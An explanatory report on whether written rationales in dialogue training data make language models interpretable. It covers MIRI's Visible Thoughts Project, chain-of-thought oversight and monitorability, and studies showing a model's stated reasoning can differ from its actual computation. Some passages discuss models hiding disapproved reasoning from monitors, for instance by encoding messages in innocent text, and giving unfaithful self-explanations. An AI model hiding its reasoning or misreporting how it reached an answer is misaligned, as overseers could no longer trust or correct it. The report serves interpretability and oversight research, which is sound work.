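# Do written rationales in dialogue training data make a model's responses more interpretable?

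## What a rationale in dialogue training data is

A dialogue model is a language model that takes the conversation so far and produces the next turn. Developers train such models on large collections of conversations, most of which record only what the speakers said. Some collections also include a short written reason for a response, or for a judgement of someone's utterance. Researchers call this reason a rationale or an explanation.

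In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets with such reasons, mostly outside dialogue. They found that researchers use the reasons to give a model extra training signal for the task itself, to teach it to explain its own outputs, and to evaluate the explanations it produces. Teaching a model to explain itself could make it more interpretable, meaning that a person can understand why it responded as it did. Researchers disagree about whether this works, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the data, such as who wrote the reason and whether the model produces it before or after the response.

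### How a model learns from dialogue

Call the conversation so far the context, c, and the next turn the response, u. Software splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, give the standard formula, which in the letters used here reads:

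p(u | c) = p(u₁ | c) × p(u₂ | c, u₁) × … × p(uₘ | c, u₁, …, uₘ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded responses more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the response, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0.

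The training loss does not measure the speaker's reasons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, someone is delighted to hear that a house has a buyer, and the conversation never states why this is good news. They treat this unstated common sense as a latent variable, which shapes the response but does not appear in the conversation. A model that produces the delighted reply on another basis, such as "buyer" and "happy" often occurring together, can reach the same loss as a model that has learned the right connection.

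A dataset with rationales records part of the hidden variable. Each example holds a context c, a response u and a rationale r, and training can apply the same token-by-token loss to r. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the largest dialogue dataset discussed here, contains about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker brings up something harmful or troubling and the other steers the talk in a better direction. In one, the first speaker opens with "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and a later reply rests on the rule of thumb "You should look out for others." The rule is r, the reply is u, and everything said before the reply is c.

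### Forms and authors

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort explanations by their form. One form is the highlight, a part of the input that an annotator marks as important. In the overdose message, an annotator might mark "overdose" and "didn't tell anyone". A good highlight is short and sufficient to support the label, and some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that it includes all the supporting evidence. Highlights cannot express a reason that is missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a comment labelled as free of personal attacks, where there is nothing to mark because the reason for the label is an absence. Highlights in the overdose message also cannot express the duty to look out for others, because the message doesn't mention it.

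Free-text explanations don't have that limit because the annotator may write anything. Structured explanations are also written in ordinary language but follow a set pattern, such as a chain of facts leading to an answer, or the cause-and-effect form that Zhou and colleagues use, as in "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy". A rule of thumb is a free-text explanation limited to one sentence that states a social norm.

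People wrote or marked the explanations in more than 90 per cent of the datasets in the review. They were usually crowdworkers, sometimes students or experts, and in a few cases the researchers themselves, as with a set of school-science explanations built from facts the researchers had composed. More recently, language models have written some of the explanations. Zhou and colleagues first asked workers to explain dialogue responses, but the quality was very uneven. They then had a language model generate 6,000 candidates for 1,200 conversations and asked people only to check them, and 1,560 passed. *Leveraging Machine-Generated Rationales to Facilitate Social Meaning Detection in Conversations* (2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write out the speaker's intention, the speaker's assumptions and the implicit information in each turn, to help label emotions and ways of resisting persuasion.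 ProsocialDialog combines the two methods, since its workers could write their own rule or pick one from a list, parts of which a model had generated.

In these cases, the rationale almost never comes from the model it will later be used to explain. An annotator writes why a person might say something, or why a label is right, and the model learns to produce similar text. The training loss rewards closely matching the annotator's words, but it doesn't measure whether those words describe how the model produced its own response.

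Human-written rationales also differ in whether they came before or after the response. ProsocialDialog's workers chose a rule and then wrote a reply to fit it, so the rule could have shaped the reply. Zhou and colleagues collected explanations for responses that already existed in other datasets, without asking the original speakers. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who explains someone else's label may be offering a hypothesis, or at worst a guess, and they advise collecting the label and the reason from the same person where possible.

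### What the reason is a reason for

The review defines an explanation as an answer to why an input has a certain label. Conversations don't always have labels, and the written reasons in dialogue data answer at least three different questions.

Some rationales explain why a speaker replied in a particular way. Rules of thumb do this, as do Zhou and colleagues' explanations. *CICERO* (2022), a collection of about 53,000 inferences drawn from 5,600 dialogues, does so only partly, because annotators recorded causes and motivations but also later events and emotional reactions, which are consequences of an utterance rather than reasons for it. Even a good reason can support very different responses. For example, "You should look out for others" supports an urgent question about the victim, a gentle reproach, or advice for next time.

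Other rationales explain why an utterance was given a particular label. Besides its rules, ProsocialDialog contains 497,043 safety judgements, each with a reason. Three annotators read the troubling speaker's words, decided whether they were casual, needed caution or needed human intervention, and wrote a sentence to justify the choice. For the overdose message, an annotator might write, "The speaker left a person in danger" (an invented example). This sentence explains the judgement but not how to reply to the message. A model trained on these reasons may be a safety classifier that never talks to the user.

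Another kind of rationale explains why someone preferred one response to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five annotators compare two model responses to the same prompt, rate them on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justify the rating in one or two sentences. The published set has 40,476 such comparisons. Developers usually use preference data to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses while the dialogue model is being trained. The justification gives an annotator's reasons for preferring a finished response, so it played no part in producing either one, and a dialogue model trained on the reward model's scores may never be trained on its text.

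A finding about one of these types is therefore by itself weak evidence about the others. Reasons for responses are the most direct case because the model can produce the reason and the response together.

### Before or after the response

A model that produces both has to put one of them first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two arrangements for prediction tasks, and they carry over to dialogue with a change of letters:

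Rationale-first: p(u, r | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | c, r)

Rationale-after: p(u, r | c) = p(u | c) × p(r | c, u)

In the rationale-first order, the model writes the reason from the context alone, then writes the response from both the context and the reason. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that current models write before an answer, has the same structure, although Sun notes that its inventors wanted better answers more than explanations. Kim and colleagues describe their version, a rule followed by a reply, as chain-of-thought reasoning for response generation. In the rationale-after order, the model finishes the response before it starts writing the reason.

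An early example of such training came from outside dialogue. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each with a label for how the two relate (entailment, contradiction or neither), and asked them to explain each label in writing. The researchers then trained one network to predict a label first and then explain it, and another to write an explanation from which a further network inferred the label.

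Both formulas are exact ways of splitting up the same joint probability, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit the same data in either order. A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose that for the overdose message there are only two possible rules and two possible replies, and that the training data contain them in these proportions:

| Rule | Reply urges the speaker to get help | Reply lets the matter pass |
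|---|---|---|
| "You should look out for others." | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "You should mind your own business." | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A rationale-first model learns to write the first rule with probability 0.7 and, if it does, to urge help with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A rationale-after model learns to urge help with probability 0.7 and, if it does, to add the first rule with probability of about 0.86. Both produce the top-left pair 60 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the finished pairs, without their order, could not tell the models apart.

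The two models behave differently if someone replaces the rule the model wrote with "You should mind your own business." In the rationale-first model, the probability of urging help falls to 0.1/0.3, or one third, because the model now conditions its reply on the new rule. In the rationale-after model, the probability stays at 0.7 because the reply was written before the rule was replaced.

The order of the rationale and response determines only what is possible. A rationale-first model may learn to ignore its rationale, in which case p(u | c, r) is the same for every r and editing the rationale does not change the response distribution. A rationale-after model may accurately explain a response it has already produced. In either order, training on rationales can also change responses, because the loss on the rationale updates parameters that the model also uses for the response. If the rationale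 stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the context for the next turn and can influence that turn.

### Four properties of a rationale

Discussions of whether rationales make a model interpretable use several standards, and a rationale can meet one while failing another.

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader, while faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two. They give an example close to this report's subject, a system that learns from human explanations to generate text justifying a decision it has already made. This training encourages plausible text but doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines a plausible interpretation as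 one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. For the same reason, comparing the model's rationale with the annotator's, the most convenient measure a dialogue dataset offers, does not test faithfulness. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they recommend judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

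Simulatability is how well a reader of the rationale can predict the model's output on a changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) splits it into generality, which is whether the explanation also reveals how the model handles other inputs, and precision, which is whether the predictions readers draw from it match what the model does. In the usual experiment, a reader sees the original input and output, predicts the output on a changed input, then predicts again after seeing the explanation. The gain in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test on yes/no questions, so their result may not hold for conversation. With language models as the readers, reasoning elicited before the answer raised accuracy by 0.302 on average for a weaker reader and 0.149 for a stronger one.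 Explanations written after the answer could not have influenced it, yet they raised accuracy by about as much, 0.315 and 0.156.

Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect a property of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) focus on dangerous actions. They measure monitorability because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. They grade two components from 0 to 4: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the output).

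Another measure uses a cue, a piece of information added to the prompt to sway the answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the successful runs with the cue and finds the share that a monitor attributed to it. It then divides that share by the minimum share of those successes that the cue must have caused, and caps the result at 1. If a cue lifts the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, it must have caused at least half of the successes. A monitor that attributes 30 per cent of them to the cue scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

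The overdose exchange shows how a rationale can meet one of these standards and fail another. Apart from the opening message and the rule, the details of this example are invented. A model answers the message with "Is the person all right? Please call for help if this ever happens again" and gives the rationale "You should look out for others." Most readers would accept that. But if the model sends this reply to any message containing the word "overdose", the rule is plausible but unfaithful. It also fails on simulatability. If the speaker had instead watched a stranger collapse in the heat and told no one, a reader who trusted the rule would predict another plea to call for help, but the model would reply about the weather. The rationale "The message contains the word overdose" would be faithful and would let a reader predict the model well, but hardly anyone would find it a good reason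 for the reply.

If the list of trigger words were longer and included "collapse", "bleeding" and "unconscious", the rule about looking out for others would predict the replies in nearly every emergency a reader is likely to try. Its simulatability would be high, but it would be no more faithful.

To illustrate monitorability, suppose the speaker adds the cue "I think strangers' problems are none of my business", and the model now approves of the silence. If the model wrote "The user doesn't want to get involved, so I'll agree" before replying, a monitor could see that the user's opinion swayed the reply, even if the rationale left out a dozen other influences. If it wrote "People have a right to privacy" instead, many readers would find the reason respectable, but a monitor would find no trace of the cue. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that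 reasoning can be an incomplete record of what a model did and still be worth reading, as the first rationale is.

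## The view that written thoughts let us see how a model works

If a model writes its reason before its reply, and the reply depends on that reason, part of the process behind the reply is in plain English. People can read the reason and change it to see how the reply changes. Supporters of this view hope developers can train models to work this way, using examples in which people wrote down their thoughts as they composed each turn.

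The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried to collect such examples on a large scale. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, based on the hypothesis that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. The training might also make them more capable, although that was not the goal.

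The project used text adventures, games in which a player types what a character does and a dungeon master replies with what happens next. Language models were already running such games with modest success. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, gave two reasons for the choice. English paragraphs were among the things that models of the time produced best, and an unusually introspective author could plausibly write down how and why they chose each paragraph. A text adventure is also a dialogue, in which the story so far is the context, the dungeon master's thoughts are the rationale, and the text that the player reads is the response.

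### One step of an annotated adventure

MIRI's example takes place at a magical academy on the first day of classes. The protagonist, always called Prota in the thoughts, is going to breakfast with a roommate named Lior when they hear a shout. The player asks Lior what the shout was.

The next step begins with the dungeon master's thoughts. Another first-year student, Morven, has just discovered a zombie and will attack it with fire, out of sight of the other two. The dungeon master then reasons that Lior knows the shout came from Morven and that Morven is a Fire mage, but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will fear that she is going to start a fire. Because he and Prota get along, he will tell Prota what he really thinks.

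The prompt comes after the thoughts. Here, "prompt" means the text that the model outputs to prompt the player. In this prompt, Lior says that the shout sounded like Morven and that he hopes the academy won't burn down. The player then types an action, asking whether they should go and look or whether that is too dangerous. A short thought notes that Prota is talking to Lior, and the outcome restates the player's question as part of the story. In a later guide for authors, MIRI counted six parts to a step, because it also left room straight after the prompt for thoughts, where the dungeon master could note new facts worth remembering. That space is empty in the step about Morven.

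The player sees none of the thoughts. From the prompt alone, Morven seems to be a careless student with a dangerous talent. An operator who also reads the thoughts knows that there is a zombie, that Morven has a good reason to shout, and that Lior is wrong about what is happening.

The announcement used punctuation to separate different kinds of thought:

| Mark | Subject of the thought | Example |
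|---|---|---|
| None | The fictional world | "The shout is by somebody who just discovered a zombie." |
| (Parentheses) | The story as a story | The shout introduces the opening premise. |
| [Square brackets] | A fact to remember for later | "Morven is a Fire mage." |
| {Braces} | The dungeon master's own thinking | I've run out of ideas, so I should go back to the shout. (Invented example) |

The marks can be combined. For example, a note that the quest will be of medium length is in both parentheses and square brackets, because it concerns the story and the dungeon master will need it later.

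MIRI named the first two kinds of thoughts after Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. Watsonian thoughts concern events inside the fictional world, and Doylist thoughts concern the telling of the story. If Holmes meets a thief in an alley, a Watsonian explanation is that the thief was walking back from the pub. A Doylist explanation is that the characters were stuck and needed a new clue.

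The distinction matters for interpretability because only the Doylist answer explains why the author wrote the scene. The zombie explains why Morven shouted, but not why the dungeon master put the shout in the story. A model that produced only Watsonian thoughts could give a full and consistent account of its fictional world while revealing little about why it chose one event over another. Watsonian thoughts can still affect the response, as Lior's ignorance of the zombie does.

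### The dataset

MIRI called each story a run and wanted runs of about 1,000 steps. A step would average about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of prompt, followed by a player action of 2 to 20 words. A run would therefore be roughly 300,000 words, and MIRI estimated that a skilled author could write one in two months. It planned to collect 10 runs and then about 100, which it guessed would be enough to train a model. The 100 runs would take 20 author-years and total 30 million words, about 25 million of them thoughts.

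The prizes were large for a dataset of fiction. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs that met its standard. It set aside another $1 million for anyone who could show that their process would produce 100 more, intending them to spend part of the money on writing the runs and keep the rest.

The runs were far longer than models of the time could process at once, which was about 2,048 tokens, or roughly five steps of this material. By the hundredth step, the model's input would no longer include a fact from the third unless software added it again, which is one reason to mark the facts that matter later. Many short stories would also have given the model more variety for the same number of words. But an author needs room to develop a plot, and a story that starts with zombies attacking an academy may have barely begun after 100 steps.

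The writers' thoughts were supposed to help produce the prompt. One writer who tried explaining an existing prompt instead found it much harder than thinking first and then writing the prompt. The two writers of MIRI's sample run also took turns, so neither wrote both a thought and the prompt that followed it. If the thoughts left out something the prompt needed, the second writer noticed immediately. This is stricter than asking annotators to explain other people's finished replies, as Zhou and colleagues did.

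Even so, the thoughts didn't have to determine everything in the prompt. In an example from the authors' guide, the dungeon master decides in advance that Prota will meet a magical creature in a forest, but makes it a centaur only when writing the prompt. The dungeon master then notes that the forest has centaurs, in case Prota returns. MIRI told authors to show the pieces that went into a prompt, but they didn't need to justify every detail. A model that learned perfectly from this data would therefore make some choices that never appeared in its thoughts.

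### The training plan

MIRI planned to use the dataset to fine-tune a large pretrained model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's T5. The model would work in rationale-first order, with a separate mode for each step. The first mode would take the recent history of the story and predict the next thought, and the second would take the history plus one thought and predict the next prompt. MIRI intended to train both modes with the usual loss.

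Under the plan, using the thoughts should lower the loss in the second mode, because they often contain information that the history doesn't. For example, the name "Morven" doesn't appear in the story before the dungeon master thinks of it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model working from the history alone assigns "Morven" a probability of 0.001 at the point where Lior says it, which adds 6.9 to the loss. A model that has read the thought might assign it 0.9, which adds only 0.1. A model that ignores the thoughts incurs this kind of extra loss whenever a prompt depends on something the dungeon master has just made up.

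Thoughts that state the obvious put much less pressure on the model to use them. One thought in the example is that other people in the dining hall will have heard the shout and be surprised. The model could have guessed this from the history, so it loses little by ignoring the thought. A rule of thumb such as "You should look out for others" may be closer to this kind of thought, since a message about an untreated overdose already suggests it. Detailed thoughts of the kind MIRI wanted should therefore make a response depend more strongly on its rationale than a one-sentence norm would.

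The loss doesn't reveal how either mode works. Nobody would know how the first mode arrived at the idea of a zombie, or what else the second mode took from the history as it wrote Lior's line. The written thought is the first mode's output and part of the second mode's input. The hopeful view depends on this thought containing enough of the relevant information for readers to learn something important.

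### What would have counted as success

MIRI mainly wanted the thoughts to give people some access to the system's internals, and it proposed ways to check whether they did. An untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict accurately what would happen next in the story, and sometimes answer questions about why something had happened. Operators who didn't like the direction of the story should be able to change it in a controllable way by editing the thoughts.

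Asking readers whether the thoughts sound sensible would test only their plausibility, because the first mode would probably write sensible thoughts even if the second mode didn't use them.

The prediction test measures a form of simulatability. Thoughts that read well but had no connection to the story would fail it. However, good predictions alone cannot show that the thoughts caused anything, as the example with the longer list of trigger words illustrates.

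Editing the thoughts tests whether they affect what the model writes. An operator might replace the thoughts about Morven and the zombie with "The shout is from a cook who dropped a pan" (an invented edit) and have the second mode write the prompt again. If Lior still says he hopes Morven won't burn the academy down, the model isn't using the thoughts for this part of the story. If Lior now wonders what happened in the kitchen, it probably is.

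Requiring the thoughts to be "controllable" makes the test harder to pass. Almost any change to a language model's input can change its output, so a new story is weak evidence by itself. The change in the story has to match the change in the thought. If an operator edits the thought to make Morven timid instead of aggressive, Morven should run from the zombie, while the academy, the breakfast and Lior stay the same. If the edit instead causes an unrelated change, such as a dragon arriving, the thoughts affect the story, but people can't use them to steer or understand it.

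The same method could check answers to "why" questions, which might otherwise be judged only on whether they sound plausible. If an observer says Lior mentioned fire because he knows what kind of mage Morven is, the operator could remove that knowledge from the thoughts, and from any earlier notes that repeat it, and see whether Lior still mentions fire.

These tests can show that a model's thoughts influence the story, but not that the thoughts include every important influence. For example, a model might make its stories more violent whenever the player types in an angry tone, yet never mention the tone in its thoughts. It could still pass all of the tests, because observers would predict most events correctly and edits to Morven's character would still work.

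### The authors' doubts and the end of the project

Soares wrote that he personally had little hope in alignment plans that depend on AI systems having thoughts people can read. But he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on how far modern AI systems could be made to work through readable intermediate steps. They thought GPT-3 might be completely unable to use the dataset, in which case GPT-4 or a later system might manage it. They were also unsure how much skill writing the dataset would take. They acknowledged that researchers who did have hope in readable thoughts might not accept this experiment as a test of their ideas.

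MIRI distinguished the Visible Thoughts Project from Circuits, a line of research led by Chris Olah that looks directly at what happens inside a trained network. The project would instead train a model to produce readable intermediate text, without constraining how the model did so internally. MIRI called this the less ambitious task and did not claim that it was more promising, only that it was a different approach on which progress might also be possible.

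Soares also saw a risk that the project would advance capabilities, since a model that planned its stories in writing might keep its plots and fictional world more consistent. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and it had done so in mid-2021. It went public because the private work was too slow, other groups were publishing related results, and it judged the likely gain in capabilities to be modest. It also hoped the prizes would attract someone who could run such a project with little supervision, since it regarded a shortage of such people as one of its main bottlenecks.

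In January 2022 MIRI shared a partial run, then 266 steps long, that met its standard. By 2023 writers had finished two full runs of 1,000 steps, and more were in progress. That March MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for new runs and switched to paying $10 a step. It stopped recruiting writers in October.

MIRI (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was shutting the project down. It had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. Machine learning had also changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived more than two years later. By then developers were teaching models to reason in text by other methods.

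The closing announcement mentions no trained model, and neither MIRI nor anyone else appears to have released the full dataset or published results from training on it. The hypothesis was therefore never tested in the form MIRI had planned. The failure to produce 100 runs is evidence about the cost of collecting detailed human thoughts and the difficulty of managing the work, but it is very little evidence about whether a model trained on those thoughts would have become easier to understand.

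### Reading the reasoning as a form of oversight

The idea that people might supervise an AI by reading its thoughts is older than the project. In 2021 Soares pointed to proposals by several alignment researchers that already relied on it in some form. Some of these proposals assumed that people could inspect an AI's thinking well enough to notice early signs of deception.

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, set out a more specific argument in *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Externalized reasoning was her term for chain of thought and similar methods. Researchers had recently found that prompting existing models to reason this way made them better at logical problems, and the method had produced a then-record score of 50.3 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The improvement gave the hopeful view some support because it suggested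 that the written steps helped the models reach their answers. Because the method worked with existing models, researchers could also study written reasoning without first paying for 20 author-years of fiction.

Lanham proposed using the reasoning for oversight. An overseer who sees only a model's answers has to wait for a bad one, and a deceptive model may give good answers for bad reasons. Reading the reasoning that actually produced an answer might expose the deception earlier. In the overdose conversation, an overseer who saw that the model was about to agree just to please the user could stop the reply before the user received it.

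Her argument depended on having tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and someone or something to oversee the reasoning. She admitted that "authentic" was still vague, but she wanted it to cover whatever people need to trust that no reasoning they disapprove of could go undetected. This standard is less demanding than a complete account of the model's computation, but stricter than MIRI's hope that an observer could sometimes explain an event in a story.

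Like MIRI, Lanham relied in her tests on researchers' ability to edit written reasoning as well as read it. If they change a step and the answer stays the same, that step may not have mattered. She described her first tests as far from foolproof.

Lanham suggested building models that pass by giving them fewer layers. A language model processes each token through a fixed sequence of layers, so a model with fewer of them can do less step-by-step work internally before writing something down. It might then depend more on its written steps. She also suggested training a second system to predict the final answer from the model's internal state while the model was still reasoning, and penalising the model whenever the prediction was right. This would discourage the model from settling on an answer early and then writing a justification. Lanham offered both ideas as sketches, and she noted that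 developers will only use a safer model if it is reasonably competitive with ordinary ones.

Automated tools could do most of the oversight by scanning the reasoning for deception or plans to gain power and blocking the model's action if they found any. Developers could also train the model to produce reasoning that people approve of, but Lanham was wary of this because the model might learn to hide the reasoning that people dislike, possibly by encoding messages in innocent-looking text.

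One objection is that harmful behaviour doesn't always involve a harmful thought. People have driven many species to extinction by changing their environment without thinking about the animals. An AI system could harm people in the same way, and an overseer would find no harmful thought in its reasoning. On a smaller scale, a model may give dangerous advice in conversation because its reasoning left out the user's circumstances. Lanham's proposal was meant to catch models that reason in ways people would reject, and she accepted that it would leave other dangers in place.

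Many decisions are also easier to make than to explain. A mathematical proof consists largely of steps that someone can write down, but the reasons for taking a particular tone with a frightened person may be harder to put into words. A model that had to justify every such choice in writing might reply less well. This problem particularly affects dialogue, so success with mathematics would be limited evidence that the approach works in conversation.

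The proposal also faces the difficulty that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, since anyone who could check directly that the reasoning was authentic would not need to read it. Editing tests partly avoid this because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Lanham later joined Anthropic, an AI company, where researchers developed measures of this kind for question answering. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* summarised the first results in July 2023. Models' written reasoning sometimes affected their answers and sometimes did not, depending on the task and the size of the model.

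## The view that rationales only resemble reasons

Lanham asked for tests because a model's written reasoning might not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Sceptics go further and argue that training a model on written reasons gives no grounds to expect that it would be.

Their argument starts with the annotator. Someone reads the message about the overdose and writes down why a person might urge the speaker to get help. A model then trains on that sentence. For a rationale-first model, the loss on one example is:

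loss = −log p(r | c) − log p(u | c, r)

Neither term measures how the model arrived at its probabilities, so a model that reacts to trigger words can have the same loss as one that has learned to recognise a person in danger.

The loss can even penalise an accurate rationale. Suppose a model urges the user to get help whenever a message contains the word "overdose", while the annotator's rationale is "You should look out for others". Using invented numbers, suppose that before training on rationales the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "The message contains the word overdose" and 0.05 to the annotator's sentence. The first term of the loss is then 3.0. If training raises the probability of the annotator's sentence to 0.9, the term falls to 0.1. The model now predicts the annotator's rationale better, but if the word "overdose" still determines the reply, the model's own rationale has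 become less faithful.

This argument shows that the training doesn't guarantee faithful rationales, but they could still be faithful. A model might learn to respond for something like the annotators' reasons because those reasons help it predict what people say. The second term of the loss also favours using the rationale when it contains information that the context lacks, as with the zombie in MIRI's story. The argument is strongest for predictable rationales and for those that come after the response.

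### Why readers' approval cannot settle the matter

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about plausibility implies that developers can't fix the problem by training the model on rationales that people rate highly, because the raters don't know what the model computed. For the same reason, annotators can't write examples of faithful rationales for the model to copy.

Showing that explanations help people isn't enough either, because an explanation can help without showing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights.

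The same caution applies to systems designed to be interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence, so a model that writes a rule before its reply has to pass the same tests as any other.

However, their argument allows for experiments such as Lanham's editing tests. Working out what caused a reply takes much more work than reading the model's written rationale, but a researcher could do it for a few replies and use the results to check whether the rationales can be trusted for others.

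### Four requirements for a faithful rationale

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text alone is not enough to explain a model's output. They define a faithful explanation as a simplified but correct account of the causes in the model's computation. It can omit minor details but must meet four requirements. The overdose exchange can illustrate them, with a model that writes the rule "You should look out for others" before urging the speaker to call for help.

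Causal relevance means each step of the reasoning affects the conclusion. Barez and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing a statement with its opposite. If the model's rule becomes "You don't need to look out for others" and the model gives the same reply, the rule didn't affect the reply.

Causal dependence means the stated reasons produce the conclusion, not some hidden factor. Suppose the speaker had added, "My sister says I should call for help next time", and the model just repeated the sister's advice. The rule would be a good reason for the reply, but the model would have taken its advice from the sister.

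A rationale is complete if it includes every critical cause of the response. The rule could completely explain why the model urges the speaker to call for help without explaining the wording, because it would support a harsh reproach equally well. If the model's tone was gentle because the speaker's spelling suggested a child, the rule omits the main cause of the tone.

Reasoning is sound when it meets the standards of its subject, such as logic in a proof. For example, looking out for others is a sound reason to call for help, but a poor reason to advise someone to stay silent so that nobody gets into trouble.

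Soundness doesn't fit well with the other requirements. Barez and colleagues say that it isn't strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly, but then describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. If a model advised silence because it confused looking out for people with protecting them from the police, a rationale describing this confusion would be unsound but accurate, and a reader would still learn from it why the model replied as it did.

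Barez and colleagues consider some failures more serious than others. They call a rationale actively misleading if it justifies an answer that really came from a cue. They consider it partly useful if it contains an error that the model silently corrects, as when a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step. If the model takes a shortcut that the rationale omits, they think the rationale may still be useful once researchers have validated it. Most of their evidence for these failures comes from question answering and mathematics.

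### Many processes, one story

Barez and colleagues think some of these failures result from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Many components of a transformer work in parallel, so a model dividing 24 by 3 may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the eight times table and calculate it. They argue that a written rationale can capture at most one of these routes because it presents one step after another.

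A reply in conversation could also have parallel causes. Separate components of the model might respond to the drug, the speaker's guilt and the usual wording of safety advice, and each might make the same reply more likely.

Replacing a statement with its opposite may not change the output, even if the statement matters, because something else may be enough to produce the same output. Suppose the rule and the word "overdose" are each enough to make the model urge the user to get help. Reversing only the rule or removing only the word would have no effect, so a researcher who tested them separately could conclude that neither mattered.

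A rationale can be faithful even when the model computes in parallel, because a sentence can describe two causes that acted together. For example, a model could write, "I considered both the danger to the stranger and your feelings of guilt." Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness also allows a simplified account. The claim that models usually give a single, neat explanation when several parallel processes matter needs evidence. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from smaller models and may not carry over fully to larger ones.

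### How a model added 36 and 59

One of their main examples comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, internal components that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others on a particular input.

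For 36 + 59, they found two parallel routes. In the first, which estimated the size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which found the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

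The researchers also asked the model the question in conversation. It answered 95, and they asked how it had got there. The model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a different process. Their conclusion is very close to the sceptics' argument about annotators.

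The example is limited evidence about chain of thought. The model gave its explanation after the answer, and a model that wrote out the carrying first might have used it. The explanation was also partly right, since one route did combine 6 and 9.

The trace is also imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues found their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their copy of the model doesn't fully match the original. To check their findings, they changed features in the original. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

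Another case in the same paper supports a more hopeful view. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers had not mentioned this condition, but the trace showed that features for pre-eclampsia had contributed to the answer. When they suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

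The rationale the model wrote after its answer therefore named a real cause of that answer. Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a single textbook case and that their diagram shows only some of the causes. Still, the medical and arithmetic explanations both sound sensible, and a reader couldn't tell from the text alone which was accurate.

### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published research that may help explain why some rationales match a model's computation better than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) examines which parts of a model's internal state it can put into words. The researchers measured how small changes at each layer affect what the model writes now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

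J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in layer ℓ)

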